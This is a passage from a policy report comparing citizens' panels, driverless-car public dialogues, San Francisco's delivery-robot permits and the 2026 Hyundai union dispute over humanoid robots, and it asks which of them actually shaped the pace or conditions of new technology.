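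This is a good defence of panels that advise. It is weaker when a leader promises in advance to do whatever the panel recommends, because the panel then makes the decision in practice, though the leader keeps the legal power. Moon's promise therefore made the panel effective but also made its authority questionable. A commissioner can reduce this problem by promising less, for example to follow the panel unless parliament votes otherwise, or to publish reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

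A panel stops resembling the public once it has deliberated. The Korean participants began with the same spread of opinions as everyone else, but after weeks of reading that other people had not done, they ended with a much larger majority for finishing the reactors. An opponent of the reactors who was not on the panel can reasonably ask why she should accept a conclusion she did not reach herself. The best answer is to let her check the conclusion, and the Korean sourcebook, with its opposing chapters, gave outsiders more to go on than the private talks in which Danish panels reached their consensus.

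The objection that citizens' panels are unelected also applies to other bodies that make decisions about technology. Without a panel, a regulator, a company board or a few ministers would often decide, and voters have little control over regulators or company boards. When Arcep moved the 5G auction by five months, nobody complained that its officials were unelected, because parliament had given them that job by law. A parliament could also give a citizens' panel its authority by law, so that it didn't depend on one president's promise.

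### Assemblies on artificial intelligence since 2025

In April 2024 Tang's ministry aimed to hold at least two assemblies a year like the one on information. Tang left office the following month. Elsewhere the idea has attracted campaigners more than governments, and no citizens' assembly on artificial intelligence in 2025 or 2026 appears to have produced a government decision.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign for governments to use community assemblies and worldwide citizen deliberation in managing artificial intelligence. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026 and was working in September on a guide for organisers of local assemblies. Its recommendations of 31 July were for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum where governments exchange views but cannot pass laws or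 grant permits.

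## Public dialogues on driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for general-purpose robots in public places. Both move by themselves among people who did not choose to have them there and have little say over their software. The cars also came first. Britain held its first large workshops on them in 2018 and passed a law on them in 2024, and several American cities already have paid services.

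The organisers of these dialogues wanted to know what people thought. Unlike South Korea's president with the reactor panel, they did not promise to do what the participants recommended.

### Workshops in five British places, 2018

Between October and December 2018, the Department for Transport held workshops on self-driving vehicles in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes. It ran them with Sciencewise, a government programme for public dialogue on new technology. McCool (2019), in *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, reports that 158 people attended at least two of the three sessions, which lasted an evening, a full day and a half-day. ("CAV" stands for connected and automated vehicle.) Participants questioned engineers, academics and officials. Those in Millbrook and Milton Keynes could also ride in a highly automated car or a self-driving pod, and nine people in Leeds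 tried a simulator.

The experience made driverless roads seem further away to some participants. The pod moved at ten miles an hour, and the car had a safety driver ready to take over. Participants concluded that such vehicles would not be common for at least 20 to 30 years.

Most participants were positive about the likely effects, but they set conditions. They wanted proof that the vehicles were safe and secure, benefits that everyone could enjoy, gains for society and jobs, control over their own transport choices, clear rules on accountability, and a new oversight body. They wanted the new body because they expected manufacturers to compete to get vehicles on the roads first, and some doubted that the government had the ability or the incentive to restrain them.

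Most participants also preferred a slow transition, so that people could decide for themselves whether and when to switch. Some wanted a fast one, to shorten the time that driverless cars and human drivers would share the roads. A panel on robots might divide the same way, since a warehouse where people and robots work side by side may be more dangerous than one with robots alone.

The workshops were most useful on who pays after a crash. Many participants arrived confused about insurance. Specialists told them that parliament had already legislated on it and that much of the liability would fall on the manufacturer. Most people who heard this stopped worrying, but those who had no chance to talk to a specialist remained concerned.

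Participants were fairly positive when they voted on set questions but talked mainly about their worries in discussion, so the results could support either a cheerful or a cautious summary. In *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions*, Stilgoe, who helped to run the workshops, writes that the transport minister George Freeman chose the cheerful one. Stilgoe agreed that people were excited but thought policymakers still had a lot of work to do.

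### Workshops and trials in 2022

The Department for Transport held a second set of workshops in 2022, in Manchester, Taunton and the rural town of Alnwick. There were 177 core participants and 64 others from groups such as teenagers, disabled people and people who seldom go online, according to the department's report, *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023). They met over three weeks and took part in a trial conducted by Aurrigo, which makes self-driving vehicles. The core participants started out more optimistic about technology than the other people the researchers surveyed, so their views were probably more favourable than the public's.

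The most persuasive information for participants was that human error contributes to a high percentage of collisions. After hearing this, they largely assumed that self-driving vehicles could make roads safer. This was premature, because the figure does not measure how often a computer would make different mistakes.

Participants expected a gradual rollout that began with shared and public transport. They wanted the vehicles to be publicly owned and operated, to keep fares affordable, and strongly regulated before problems arose. People in Alnwick and Taunton thought the vehicles would suit cities better, while people in Manchester thought they would suit towns and the countryside. The department attributed this to the difficulty of imagining the vehicles in use. People may also have seen more problems on the roads they knew best.

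### The American and international forums of 2019

Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizens' debates, coordinated an international series of one-day forums on driverless cars in 2019. Its American partner was the Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University. CSPO belongs to ECAST, the network whose nuclear waste project ended before any citizens met. According to CSPO's *Our Driverless Futures*, more than 300 people attended the forums in Boston, Washington, Phoenix and Buffalo.

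Participedia's *Participatory Technology Assessment* describes three stages in ECAST's method. In the first, small groups of citizens discuss the subject with little or no briefing, so that experts do not frame it for them, and a workshop of experts and stakeholders then helps choose the questions. In the second, about 100 citizens meet at each site for the main deliberation. In the third, the organisers take the initial results back to stakeholders and ask what to analyse further.

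For the Buffalo forum on 3 August, the regional transport planning body selected 100 people from more than 250 applicants, according to GBNRTC's *Community Forum on Automated Mobility* (2019), and the organisers of the international series paid each participant $100. Of the 96 who came, 57 had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants sat at tables of seven or eight with a facilitator, watched short videos and filled in worksheets, individually and in groups. One session covered whom they trusted to decide on matters such as safety, privacy and fairness.

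| Dialogue | Date | Participants | Time each person gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workshops, five places | October to December 2018 | 158 | Up to three sessions, about two days |
| American forums, four cities | Spring and summer 2019 | More than 300 | One day |
| International debate, including the American forums | 2019 | 945 in the published analysis | One day |
| British workshops and trials, three places | 2022 | 241 | Sessions over three weeks |

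Sources give different figures for the size of the international debate. The analysis in *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility* (Chng, Kong and colleagues, 2021) covers 945 participants in 15 cities. Missions Publiques, the organiser, reports 17 territories in nine countries for 2019 in *International Citizens’ Dialogue on Driverless Mobility*. Its *What do people want?* (2019) gives 24 local dialogues, probably including the seven pilot events held in France and the United States in 2018.

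People in every city were optimistic, but they trusted the vehicles less as the level of automation rose. Chng and colleagues suspect that this was partly because organisers described automation as a ladder of levels, which may have made the higher ones look harder and therefore more dangerous. The American results suggest that people also had a better reason for distrust, which was that they might suddenly have to take over. An analysis from George Washington University found that discomfort jumped between level 2, where the driver does much of the work and keeps watching the road, and level 3, where the car drives but may require a person to take over. Many experts share that worry, because people are bad at quickly returning their attention to the road.

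The American participants were also divided on whether driverless vehicles would reduce harm from crashes, the main benefit developers promise. They expected both private and public transport to cost more.

Across the 15 cities, people preferred driverless public transport to other uses of the technology and trusted national governments most to lead its introduction. In Greater Manchester, 45 of 57 residents chosen by lot preferred the public transport model (Obijiaku, 2020, *Citizens' Conversation on Driverless Vehicles*). Keolis, a public transport operator that would gain from such a result, was a partner in the project. But the British participants in 2022 wanted much the same thing without Keolis's involvement, so the preference is probably genuine.

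### What were the cars for?

Jack Stilgoe and Tom Cohen, researchers at University College London who worked on the 2018 workshops, argue that organisers of such exercises tend to measure whether people will accept the cars, while participants also ask what the cars are for. Critics of Robotics4EU made a similar complaint.

Some participants have questioned whether driverless cars are needed. McCool reports that some people in 2018 worried that the technology was arriving without a strong rationale, and that some who would never use it thought the money should go to existing public transport. In 2022, people in Manchester saw few benefits in a driverless vehicle that they couldn't get from improvements such as running an existing bus later into the night. Some organisers leave more room for such questions. *The politics and imaginary of ‘autonomous vehicles’* reports on group conversations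 held across Europe to learn about citizens' expectations, values and visions rather than their opinions.

The organisers' interest in acceptance is also well documented. *The politics of autonomous vehicles* (Stilgoe and Mladenović, 2022) reports that when an expert group advising the European Commission began work, a senior official told its members not to discuss whether automation was desirable or feasible, and that the main objective was to increase public trust and acceptance. Some developers were blunter in interviews for *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, describing human drivers as the biggest barrier to driverless cars and speaking of a need to educate the public.

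The British government was more careful, calling its 2018 exercise a dialogue on "acceptability", meaning whether the technology might be desirable and on what terms. But the organisers gave low priority to a planned question about the government's role, to make time for a discussion of sharing vehicles. Sciencewise requires officials who commission a dialogue to be potentially willing to change their minds. The Department for Transport's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019), an independent evaluation by the consultancy 3KQ, found that the workshops were unlikely to change the goals of the government's strategy substantially. They did influence how officials planned to meet those goals, mainly through the strategy's wording and how they talked about the technology.

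Whether organisers treat people as customers or as citizens affects what they learn. In 2018 most participants preferred a private driverless car to a shared one for themselves, yet many thought the government should give priority to public transport. A car company's market research would have found only the preference for a private car. Stilgoe presents the workshops as an attempt to hear from citizens, and he thinks their conclusions should start a collaboration between innovators and regulators rather than endorse or veto a technology.

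Stilgoe and Cohen's claims about the organisers are better supported than their claims about the participants. Only some people in the British workshops questioned the purpose of the cars, and most were positive. The international forums allowed participants to reject driverless vehicles, since one of the four scenarios was to stop at level 2 automation and spend public money on the existing transport system. Most of the Greater Manchester group still chose automated public transport. However, the other three scenarios all involved driverless vehicles, which may have made refusal seem unusual.

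British participants in 2018 mostly thought that driverless cars were coming whatever they said. Someone who believes this will ask for safety tests and fair prices, because asking for fewer cars seems pointless. High acceptance in such a workshop may therefore include a good deal of resignation.

### From the workshops to the Automated Vehicles Act

In 2018 the government also asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, to design a legal framework for self-driving vehicles. They held three written consultations and published their recommendations in January 2022. The Automated Vehicles Act, based largely on these recommendations, became law on 20 May 2024.

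Several of its provisions match what workshop participants wanted. Ministers must write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Most participants in 2018 had said a better average would not be enough for them.

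The act makes a company responsible for how its vehicle drives itself, and generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how it drives in that mode. Workshop participants had wanted this too, but the idea did not come from them. The law commissions proposed the same approach in November 2018, while the workshops were still going on, and parliament had passed the insurance rules that July. Lawyers needed to know who was responsible because existing law assumed that every car had a driver, and manufacturers and insurers needed to know what they would have to pay for.

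Access for disabled people is a more plausible case of public influence. When officials decide whether to permit a driverless passenger service, they must consider whether it will help them learn how to serve older and disabled people. The operator must publish reports on how it meets these passengers' needs and keeps all passengers safe. Participants in both sets of British workshops cared about access, and many women in the 2018 workshops worried about sharing a vehicle with strangers with no driver present. Disability organisations had also been arguing for access, and the government's advisers on disabled people's transport were represented on the group that oversaw the 2018 workshops. The workshops probably strengthened a demand that officials were already hearing.

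The act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think a vehicle can drive itself when it cannot. Participants in 2018 had found that the words "autonomous" and "autopilot" left it unclear how much driving a person would still have to do. The law commissions had recommended this measure too, and safety experts had long worried about drivers who trusted such names.

Other demands were less successful. Participants wanted a new oversight body, preferably with members from outside government and industry. The act provides for inspectors to investigate accidents but leaves the main powers with ministers and their agencies. It contains no programme for drivers who lose their jobs, nor does it require public ownership of services, which people wanted in 2022. Parliament mostly adopted the conditions that lawyers, insurers and safety experts also supported, and left out those that would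 have required the government to spend money or give up control.

The act does not limit the number of driverless vehicles, but it gives local authorities some control over how quickly they are introduced. A company that wants to run a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, and an authority that considers the vehicles unready can refuse.

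### Britain in 2026

The government plans to put the full act into effect in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that companies could run small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026. In its poll *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis*, the campaign group Clean Cities expected London to lead Europe in 2026 with a commercial service from the American company Waymo. People in the 2018 workshops had thought driverless vehicles were decades away.

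Officials are still working out what the safety standard means. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues studied public views of the standard for the Department for Transport. They recommended detailed measures of how deployed vehicles perform and more research on how to explain the standard. As Stilgoe and Mladenović point out, deciding how safe is safe enough always involves a value judgement. The act requires ministers to consult businesses, road users and road safety groups about the principles, but does not require a citizens' panel.

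### San Francisco in 2023

California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may put driverless cars on the road, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. Cities can object but have no vote. None of the four American forums took place in California, and neither agency was listed as a sponsor or partner of the one in Buffalo.

By the summer of 2023 San Francisco's transport officials and fire chief were objecting strongly because driverless cars had stopped in traffic, held up buses and got in the way of fire crews. On 10 August the commission nevertheless voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

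On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. On 24 October, less than 11 weeks after the commission's vote, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road throughout the United States, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

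One serious accident thus led the department to take Cruise's cars off the road, after months of complaints from a large city had failed to do so. The department also acted because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to tell officials properly about the dragging. A company that had been open about the same accident might have kept at least some of its cars on the road. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

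Arizona had imposed a similar restriction after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe in March 2018. The governor, who had welcomed Uber's tests, suspended them eight days later. Stilgoe and Mladenović trace the death to choices by Uber's managers and engineers, including how readily the software should ignore possible false alarms. People outside the company had no say in those choices, although the choices affected everyone who crossed the road.

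In both states an official could stop the cars quickly by withdrawing a permission that the companies depended on. This is the kind of reversible decision that Collingridge recommended. But officials used the power only after someone had been badly hurt or killed, and they acted against one company without settling how many robotaxis a city should have. San Francisco's officials had identified some of the dangers in advance but lacked the authority to act on them.

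Many general-purpose robots will need no comparable permission. A firm can put a humanoid to work in its own warehouse or shop without a city or state permit, as long as the machine meets general safety rules. After an accident, an inspector could stop a dangerous machine or order changes, but there might be no operating permit to suspend.

### New York's withdrawn proposal, 2026

In January 2026 Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, proposed letting companies run limited commercial robotaxi services outside New York City. Taxi drivers and transport unions opposed the proposal. She withdrew it in February, and her office said it lacked support, including in the legislature.

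Opponents in New York were in a much better position than officials in San Francisco. New York law still required a human driver, so the companies needed legislators to change it, and opponents only had to persuade enough of them not to. California's legislature had given state agencies the power to approve robotaxis years before, so a city that objected in 2023 had to persuade commissioners who did not answer to its voters. The New York opponents were also organised and had a stake in the outcome. Drivers who may lose their living will write to their representatives and attend hearings, while participants in a one-day forum, who are paid $100, usually have no further part in the decision.

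## City councils and trade unions that set terms for robots

San Francisco had no vote on robotaxis in 2023, but it controls its own pavements, and in 2017 it capped delivery robots at nine in the whole city. In 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor tried to keep humanoid robots out of its members' factories until the union agreed to them. A city council can refuse a permit and a union can stop a production line, although neither exists to assess technology. The citizens' panels had to persuade somebody else to act.

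### Nine delivery robots in San Francisco

In May 2017 Norman Yee, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors (the city council), proposed banning delivery robots, small wheeled machines that carried food and parcels along the pavement. The fear was that they would obstruct older people, children and people with disabilities (Darrow, 2017, *High-Tech Haven San Francisco May Kick Delivery Robots to the Curb*).

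By the autumn Yee had settled for a permit scheme. When a committee of the Board heard the proposal on 8 November, five people spoke for it and five against, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Public Safety and Neighborhood Services Committee Meeting Minutes* (2017). The supporters included the chamber of commerce and Starship Technologies, a delivery robot maker that had reason to prefer strict permits to a ban. The Board passed the measure without opposition in December, seven months after Yee's first proposal.

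The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) allows companies to test delivery robots on pavements but not to run a regular service. Its main terms are strict:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Number | Three robots per permit and nine in the city at any time |
| Duration | 180 days, with up to two extensions of 90 days |
| Places | Industrial districts, away from streets with many serious accidents, where people with disabilities have room to pass |
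| Speed | Three miles an hour |
| Supervision | A human operator within 30 feet (about nine metres) at all times |
| Information | Monthly reports to the city on test data, accidents, complaints and the businesses involved |
| Public involvement | Notices along the route and a public hearing on each application |

The cap directly limits the pace of deployment, which no law on robots or driverless cars in Europe does. The operator rule has a similar effect because it leaves applicants little to save on couriers. Applicants must also explain how they have considered possible disputes with their own workers.

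The ordinance gives opponents unusual leverage over each permit. Anyone can appeal a decision to the Board for $300, and the company cannot run its robots until the Board rules. That may take about three months, a serious delay for a permit that lasts six months.

The city can easily change course, as Collingridge advised. The permits expire quickly, officials can amend or suspend them, and the city learns from the companies' data as it goes along.

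The rules would also cover some humanoids. The ordinance defines a delivery robot as a motorised device that carries goods on the pavement for commercial purposes without a person riding on it and controlling it. A humanoid carrying groceries fits this definition, but one that greets passers-by outside a shop does not. The ordinance also doesn't cover robots inside shops, hospitals or warehouses, where the city doesn't own the floor.

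### What the companies did, and what applies in 2026

The ordinance's effect on each company depended on where it already operated. 4brad's *San Francisco bans delivery robots*, a critical article by an adviser to Starship, explains that Starship had given only a couple of demonstrations in San Francisco and accepted the ordinance. It was already operating in Redwood City, to the south. Marble, a rival already running robots in San Francisco, had more to lose. A city can therefore keep robots off its own pavements fairly easily, but it has much less influence over how fast the industry develops when a neighbouring city allows them.

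San Francisco's permit scheme for sidewalk delivery robots has outlasted the dispute that produced it. The city revised the Public Works application form, *Autonomous Delivery Device (ADD) on Sidewalks*, in January 2025, and was still telling residents how to appeal against a permit in 2026. In 2019 all 11 members of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors sponsored a broader ordinance on new technology in public places. In it, the board complained that companies had launched many devices "without sufficient time for public review or input".

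Los Angeles also requires permission for delivery robots, but with a different aim. The city's transport department (LADOT) says in its *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) that it wants to integrate such technologies into the transport system. Both cities draw on much the same power over public space, which a city can use to restrict robots or to bring them in, depending on what its politicians want.

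### Disabled residents and the pavement

Yee's proposal started from the needs of people with disabilities, but a public hearing is not a very reliable way to learn those needs. Companies can pay staff to attend on a weekday. A wheelchair user has to hear about the meeting, get there and wait for a turn to speak, and may have to do it again for the next permit.

Some cities have a standing committee of disabled residents, such as San Francisco's Mayor's Disability Council. Such a committee can comment before councillors vote and return to the subject when the robots change, whereas a panel chosen by lot normally disbands after its report. Its members also know things that a general panel might miss. For example, a robot waiting at the top of a kerb ramp is a minor nuisance to most pedestrians, but it may force someone in a wheelchair into the road.

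These committees only advise, so they depend on a council that has legal power and is willing to use it. Their members may disagree, since a blind pedestrian might want the robots removed while someone who cannot carry shopping home might be glad of them. A committee that includes both is more likely to ask for wide pavements and slow robots than for a ban.

### Hyundai's plan and the union's letter

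Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. In January 2026 the group announced that it would be able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028 (Axios, *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*, 2026). The first were to start work in 2028 at its car plant in Georgia, United States. Boston Dynamics (2026) gave 2030 as the target for wider use worldwide.

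Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea responded 17 days after the company announced its humanoid robot plan. In a letter to its members, the union warned of "employment shocks" and wrote that "not a single robot using new technology will be allowed" into the workplace without an agreement between the union and management (Reuters, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026).

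The union movement presented this as a demand for talks, although it sounds like a flat refusal. Yang Kyung-soo, head of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, which includes the Hyundai union, said in February that the aim was sufficient deliberation, not holding back technology, ETNews reported. Like a citizens' panel, the demand would make a company wait while other people discuss its plans, but the union would be one of the parties deciding.

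Hyundai's collective agreement has long required the company to notify the union of new technology that affects jobs and to discuss it in a joint committee. The union can also strike, which gives the company a reason to listen in those discussions. Since March 2026, a revised labour law known as the Yellow Envelope Act has widened the range of lawful disputes to include management decisions that affect working conditions.

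### The 2026 negotiations

Talks opened on 6 May. At the eighth round, in June, the union said Hyundai must not use artificial intelligence to replace workers and asked for joint discussions on job security. According to Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*, the company answered that existing laws were sufficient and that it was too early to predict the effect on employment. This argument recalls the problem Collingridge described. Hyundai considered the robots' effect on jobs too uncertain to discuss, although it was confident enough of their usefulness to plan for tens of thousands of them.

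On 24 June more than 86 per cent of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted for a strike. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that they wanted guarantees of employment and working conditions related to AI. They also wanted a bonus equal to 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit, which would have cost the company more than 3 trillion won (about $1.9 billion).

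Some of the talks between Hyundai Motor and its union went further than their public dispute suggested. By early July the two sides were close to a special agreement to consult each other on artificial intelligence, electric car plants, batteries and hydrogen, according to 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026). They were also reviewing a fixed monthly wage for production workers. *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (Lee, 2026) links this to automation, which threatens overtime pay. Workers who lose night shifts to a robot may keep their jobs but lose a good part of their income.

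The strikes began in mid-July and totalled 60 hours by 21 August, when the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. With two shifts a day, this stopped production for 120 hours. Industry estimates put the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales.

### Was it a strike about robots?

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) reproduces a report describing the July walkout as the car industry's first stoppage worldwide over humanoid robots. Hyundai disputed this. According to Darth Sahara's *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (2026), the company said that the demands concerned pay and working conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would go to its American plant in 2028.

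The evidence mostly supports Hyundai's account, although the company had an interest in playing down the robots. According to 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, the two sides disagreed over pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers. Robots had clearly made members more anxious and were among their formal demands. But Hyundai's workers had also gone on strike in 2025, before the company announced its plan, and it is hard to believe that 40,000 people would have given up 60 hours' wages over a machine not due in their factories for years.

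### What the union obtained

Hyundai Motor and its union reached a provisional deal on 25 August, after 111 days. In The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), the company says that both sides accept robotics and "physical" artificial intelligence, the kind that controls machines, as essential to its survival. They agreed to share information openly on new projects and respond jointly to industry changes. Hyundai will also hire 500 production workers, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028.

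Members approved the deal on 31 August with 61.55 per cent of the vote. About a fifth of members did not vote, so those in favour made up just under half of the membership.

*로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the deal as a trade between the speed of the factories' transformation and secure employment. The employment gain is real but small, since 500 jobs equal little more than one per cent of the union's membership. Little in the reported terms governs the speed of the transformation. They do not limit the number of robots, set an earliest date for their introduction or give the union a right to refuse them. The union had said in January that no robot would enter without its agreement, and in August it agreed that robots were necessary.

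The deal still has some value to the union, because information about a project gives it time to prepare and the duty to discuss new technology in a joint committee remains. The wider collective agreement comes up for negotiation in 2027, a year before Atlas is due to start work in Georgia, so the union will have another chance to ask for a veto or a limit.

A separate agreement on Hyundai's factories in Ulsan, its main base in South Korea, set more precise conditions. Hyundai plans to demolish one plant and a production line there from September 2027 and rebuild them. Herald Business reports that the workers will get priority for places at the new electric car factory and a right to return after the rebuilding. Some union members still complained that workers at Kia, Hyundai's sister company, had got better terms. A right to return is more useful to workers than a promise to respond jointly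 to change, because they can tell whether the company has honoured it.

### Atlas since the settlement

The dispute has not visibly slowed Hyundai's plans. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September the group's Georgia centre for training and testing Atlas was in full operation, and that the group still intended to use about 25,000 of the robots across Hyundai and Kia plants. *Hyundai creates RX team to accelerate Atlas humanoid robot production* (Tsai, 2026) reports that in October the group was speeding up its plans to mass-produce and sell the robot. In November Newsway reported that GlobalFoundries, which makes computer chips for other companies, would test Atlas from 2027.

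The union does not represent the workers in Georgia or at GlobalFoundries, and a strike in Ulsan gives it only indirect influence over what happens there. Its power to stop the robots will be tested when Hyundai wants to put Atlas on a Korean production line. Until then, it is too early to conclude that the union has failed to stop them or succeeded in keeping them out.

### Works councils in Germany

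A German car worker would have a different kind of protection. Employees in a German workplace can elect a works council, which is legally separate from a trade union and may not call a strike. Its powers come from the Works Constitution Act, so it does not have to win them in each round of bargaining.

The employer has to inform the council in good time about planned technical equipment, including artificial intelligence (AI), and discuss how it will affect employees. The council can bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. Its strongest right is that the employer needs its consent to introduce equipment capable of monitoring workers' behaviour or performance, which almost certainly includes a humanoid that navigates with cameras. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the council can ask a court to stop it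 from using the equipment.

In firms with more than 20 employees, an employer introducing fundamentally new working methods may also have to negotiate with the council over whether, when and how to make the change. The employer must try to reach agreement but can proceed without one. The council can then generally insist on a "social plan" that compensates workers who lose out, for example with severance pay or retraining.

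A German works council cannot stop a company from buying robots or limit how many it buys. It can require that the robots' cameras not record who takes long breaks, and it can delay the robots until it and the employer agree on such rules. The council can use these powers before anyone has been hurt or dismissed, whereas California's regulators stopped Cruise's cars only after an accident. But many German workplaces, especially small ones, have no works council, and where one exists, customers and patients cannot vote for its members.

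### Useful services and absent workers

Critics of local limits argue they keep out services people would value. In the article, Starship's adviser calls the permitted number of robots trivial, and an older person who struggles to reach the shops might agree. The limits also make it harder to find out whether the robots are a problem. Three robots on an industrial street with few pedestrians can show whether a robot stops for a person, but not what happens when 50 share a shopping street with pushchairs and wheelchairs.

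Supporters can answer that people already use the pavement and should not have to prove harm before a company has to prove safety. A city can also relax a cap more easily than it can remove a fleet that shops and customers rely on. This is a good argument for starting with nine robots, but a weaker one for keeping that limit. The ordinance required a report within a year of the first permit but set no safety standard that would allow more robots on more streets, so the test could continue indefinitely and in effect become a ban.

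A different objection to unions is that they speak for people who already have jobs. At Hyundai, many of the people affected were not represented in the negotiations, including workers at subcontractors and people who might have applied for jobs in the 2030s. Suppliers also lost money during the strikes, although they had no part in the dispute.

But the union did ask Hyundai to negotiate over subcontracted workers, and the company refused, saying those workers were not a party to the talks. The 500 new jobs will also go to outsiders. It seems unfair to blame a union for representing its members when nobody else was bargaining with the company about robots. The objection is a good reason to give other people a voice without taking away the union's, perhaps through a panel that includes subcontractors and young job seekers.

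The union's power may not last. The Asia Business Daily's *Will Hyundai Motor’s Labor Union Be Able to Strike* asks whether the union could still stop production in ten years, once robots have spread through the plants. A strike works by stopping production, so each Atlas on the line would weaken that threat a little. The union therefore has good reason to seek firm terms in 2027, while Hyundai still needs union members to build its cars.

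## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets the panels and assessment offices beside the city council, unions and legislators that acted without them.

| Case | Who took part | Mandate | Duration | Stage of the technology | Main demand | Result for pace | Result for conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish gene technology panel, 1987 | Lay panel | Advice only | About eight days | Research programme awaiting funds | Caution | None | No programme money for animal experiments; panel's role uncertain |
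| Danish environmental economics panel, 2003 | Lay panel | Advice only | About eight days | Method in growing official use | Careful use of prices for nature | None | None |
| US factory robot and layoff studies, 1981–86 | Analysts, experts, interested parties | Requests from Congress, no duty to act | 33 months for the main robot report | Few robots in use | Options, including advance notice | None | Notice of large layoffs, only partly due to the studies |
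| European Parliament's robot proposals, 2015–17 | Members of parliament, expert advisers | Commission had to explain a refusal | Two years | Early | Liability law, register, insurance | None | Parts appear in wider EU laws |
| Dutch, Finnish and British reports, 2015 and 2025 | Experts | Advice only | Under five months for the Dutch study | Early | Attention to jobs, safety and inequality | None | None |
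| Korean social robot assessment, 2019–20 | Experts, citizens' forum | Legal duty to reflect results in policy | 2019 to April 2020 | Early | Protection from dependence and data leaks | None | None traced |
| Robotics4EU workshops, 2021 | 742 citizens | Organisers pass comments on | One meeting | Early | Accountability, limits on military robots | None | Voluntary checklist |
| Korean reactors, 2017 | 471 citizens | President promised to follow the result | Three months | Nearly 30 per cent built | Finish the reactors | Three-month pause, then work resumed | None |
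| French climate convention on 5G, 2020 | 150 citizens | Proposals to go forward "without filter" | More than eight months | Before the main auction | Moratorium | None | None |
| Taiwanese online assembly, 2024 | 447 citizens | Ministry passes results on | One afternoon | In wide use | Responsible platforms, labels, fines | None | Anti-fraud law, much of it already planned |
| British driverless car workshops, 2018 and 2022 | 158 and 241 citizens | Advice only | About two days; three weeks | Trials | Safety, oversight, access, slow transition | None | Some demands match the 2024 act |
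| San Francisco delivery robots, 2017 | City council | Power to legislate | Seven months | First trials | Ban, later strict permits | Nine robots at most | Rules on speed, place and supervision |
| New York robotaxis, 2026 | Taxi drivers, unions, legislators | Law needed legislators' approval | About a month | Before commercial service | No robotaxis | Governor withdrew proposal | None |
| Hyundai and its union, 2026 | Union and company | Bargaining, with a right to strike | 111 days | Two years before first factory use | No robots without agreement | None so far | Shared information, 500 new jobs |

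No panel or assessment office in the table slowed a technology by recommending a slowdown. The government, not the panel, arranged the three-month pause in work on South Korea's reactors. The other two effects on pace came from a city council that could pass its own ordinance and from drivers and unions who only had to keep a legislature from acting. Panels and offices had somewhat more influence on the conditions placed on a technology, though others were usually asking for the same conditions.

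### Five explanations of influence

A promise by the decision-maker only partly explains the outcomes. It fits the Korean reactors but not the French 5G moratorium, and San Francisco's council had made no promise. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, calls the French convention a cautionary tale about a state that cannot keep its promise. South Korea's legal duty to reflect assessments in policy is stronger than any promise, yet no rule on social robots can be traced to it.

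An explanation based on timing fits more of the cases. In 1987 the Danish parliament was about to fund its biotechnology programme, and the American layoff studies appeared while members of Congress were promoting notice bills. Taiwan's ministry was preparing its anti-fraud law, and the law commissions were designing Britain's rules for driverless cars. The Dutch, Finnish and British experts had no comparable decision to inform, and no rule followed from their reports. The French convention is an exception, because it asked for its moratorium three months before the 5G auction and got nothing.

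Good timing can also make a panel look more influential than it is. When a bill is weeks away, officials have already settled much of its content, so a panel that wants roughly the same things will appear to have shaped it.

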